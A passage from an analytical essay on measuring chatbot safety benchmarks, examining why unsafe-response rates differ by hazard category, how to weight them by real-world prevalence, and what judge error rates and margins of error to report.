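The rate for hate is about 11 times the rate for violent crimes. There are at least three possible reasons.

**The models may behave differently across categories.** Developers may have worked hardest to prevent help with violence, weapons and child abuse, which have the three lowest rates. They may also allow some sexual content deliberately, since AILuminate treats it as acceptable in some products. In that case, the 20% rate would partly reflect a product decision that differs from MLCommons' policy.

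**The hate prompts may be harder.** Maple and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts are not a random sample of each hazard. They first tried about 12,000 practice prompts on 12 models and kept those that drew at least two responses judged unsafe. They then shortlisted the 75 remaining prompts in each category that the most models had answered safely, and two people chose the final 24.

Every chosen prompt had therefore failed on at least 2 of the 12 screening models, or 17%. In the baseline test, the hate prompts failed at about that rate, but the violent crime prompts failed only 1.6% of the time. Perhaps many of the violent crime failures in the screening were one-off responses or mistakes by the judge. These would make up a larger share of the apparent failures in a category where real failures are rare. The two panels of models could also have differed. These explanations are guesses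 without the screening results for each category.

**The definitions may differ in breadth.** The judge gives most responses two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the hazardous behaviour as acceptable and one for helping someone carry it out. A 2 on either makes the response a violation. Neutral background information about a violent crime can pass, but a complete piece of hateful writing can get a 2 for helping even if it contains no instructions, because the text itself is the harm.

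Maple and colleagues treat defamation, intellectual property, privacy and sexual content the same way. The average rate is 16.3% for these four categories and hate, and 6.8% for the other six. This fits the explanation based on definitions, but it also fits the one based on behaviour, because the six include the crimes that developers probably worry about most. Self-harm is an exception, with a rate of 14% even though MLCommons doesn't treat the text itself as the harm in that category.

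Errors by the judge could also contribute. Maple and colleagues report that it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones, but they measured this on responses to jailbreak prompts, which are harder to judge. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe, even for a perfectly safe model, yet the baseline average is 11.08%. The error rates therefore can't apply to the baseline test, and there are no published baseline error rates for each category.

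The 16-point gap between hate and violent crimes is probably not due to chance, since its margin of error is about 6 points. But chance could easily explain why hate is 3.6 points above self-harm, where the margin is about 7. Even these margins are probably too small, because they treat each category's 192 responses as independent when they come from only 24 prompts. One prompt that drew unsafe responses from all eight models would add 4.2 points to its category's rate.

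Researchers could test some of these explanations without much effort. Reading all 384 responses to the hate and violent crime prompts would show how much of the gap came from the judge, and running a fresh random sample of prompts would show how much came from how the prompts were selected. Separating behaviour from definitions would be harder, since researchers would first have to decide what kind of hateful text is equivalent to practical help with an assault.

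### How often people make each request

A chatbot that fails often on a rare request may produce fewer unsafe responses than one that fails occasionally on a common request. The 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks suggests adjusting for this by calculating

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real conversations that fall in the category. The reviewers took prevalence from WildChat's ChatGPT conversations and refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024. The formula gives these results for Claude 3 Haiku.

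| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Estimated unsafe responses per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |

The refusal rates for sexual content and violence are only about 4 points apart, but the estimated frequencies differ almost tenfold.

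These figures match the review's detailed appendix. A shorter table in the review reverses the order, with 1.15 × 10⁻² (1,150 per 100,000) for violence and 1.2 × 10⁻³ (120 per 100,000) for sexual content. Its own refusal rates would give about 1.5 × 10⁻³ for violence and 9.0 × 10⁻³ for sexual content. Someone probably swapped the two category labels. A reader who relied on the shorter table would wrongly conclude that violence was the more common problem.

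The method assumes that a chatbot refuses real requests about as often as it refuses benchmark prompts, and that every response other than a refusal is unsafe. Both assumptions are doubtful. A real request for a love scene in a novel may be much easier to answer safely than a test prompt. For self-harm, a refusal may be a poor response.

Prevalence estimates also depend on how a category is defined. Berlin and Swanda's WildChat estimate for harassment alone, 0.88%, is about six times the figure here for hate and toxicity. The reviewers acknowledge that WildChat is not a representative sample and present their estimates as illustrations.

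They also say that the adjustment preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, because every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same prevalence, but it doesn't necessarily hold for a total across categories. Claude 3 Opus refused 84.4% of the benchmark's prompts and the smaller Llama 3 model refused 70.9%, but the four estimated frequencies add up to about 2,000 unsafe responses per 100,000 conversations for Opus and 1,370 for Llama. Sexual content accounts for most of both totals, and Llama refused it more often.

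Frequency also leaves out severity. In the Haiku example, a self-harm failure would have to be about 1,000 times as harmful as a sexual content failure for total harm in the two categories to be equal. That may be plausible if one response could contribute to a death and the other is an explicit story for an adult who asked for it, but not if the explicit text described a real person without their consent.

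The reviewers recognise this problem and add severity as a third factor in another example, which estimates a company's legal costs from copyright violations. Their estimate for a platform with 1,000 daily users is roughly $10,000 a year. But the court awards they used ranged from about $345 to $2.9 million, so the same calculation could give anything from about $100 to $1 million. Copyright is also a comparatively easy case, because courts set dollar amounts for violations. Evaluators have no similar record of how badly an unsafe response about self-harm affects the person who reads it.

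The reviewers also suggest choosing test prompts in proportion to real use, but it is better to test each category thoroughly and adjust for prevalence afterwards. At the WildChat prevalence, a proportional test with 10,000 prompts would contain about five on self-harm, far too few to measure a failure rate.

### What to report with each category

A result for a category needs to come with the category's definition, the source of its prompts, the judge's error rates for that category and a margin of error. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and attack method, and the same reasoning applies to categories. Fiedler recommends checking each model's J, and whether J differs between models, before trusting a corrected comparison.

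The report for the invented case might look like this, assuming people labelled 200 unsafe and 1,000 safe responses in each category to measure the judge's errors.

| | Hate | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Demeans people for a protected characteristic | Encourages self-harm, gives a method, or ignores signs of distress |
| Source of the 1,000 prompts | Written by experts | Adapted from forum posts |
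| Observed rate | 5.5% ± 1.4 points | 4.9% ± 1.3 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.90 and 0.98 | 0.40 and 0.99 |
| Corrected rate | 4.0% (2.1% to 5.9%) | 10.0% (5.9% to 14.1%) |

The corrected ranges are wider than the observed ones because they include uncertainty about the judge as well as about the chatbot. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for calculating corrected ranges and for choosing which responses people should label so that the ranges are narrower.

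The report supports the conclusion that the chatbot violated the self-harm definition more often in this test. It doesn't show that the chatbot's safeguards are weaker for self-harm, because the forum posts may be harder to answer well than the experts' prompts. The correction also assumes the human labels are correct. Where clinicians disagree about what makes a good reply, the judge's sensitivity depends on whose labels are used, so evaluators should report the corrected rate for each group of labellers.

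Measuring judge errors in every category requires people to read many responses. If 4% of responses about hate are unsafe, they would have to read about 5,000 randomly chosen ones to find 200 that are unsafe. They could read fewer by sampling a larger share of flagged responses than unflagged ones, but would then need to weight the results to match the full test. Otherwise, the error rates could be as misleading as those that imply a perfectly safe model would have an observed unsafe rate of at least 37.9%.
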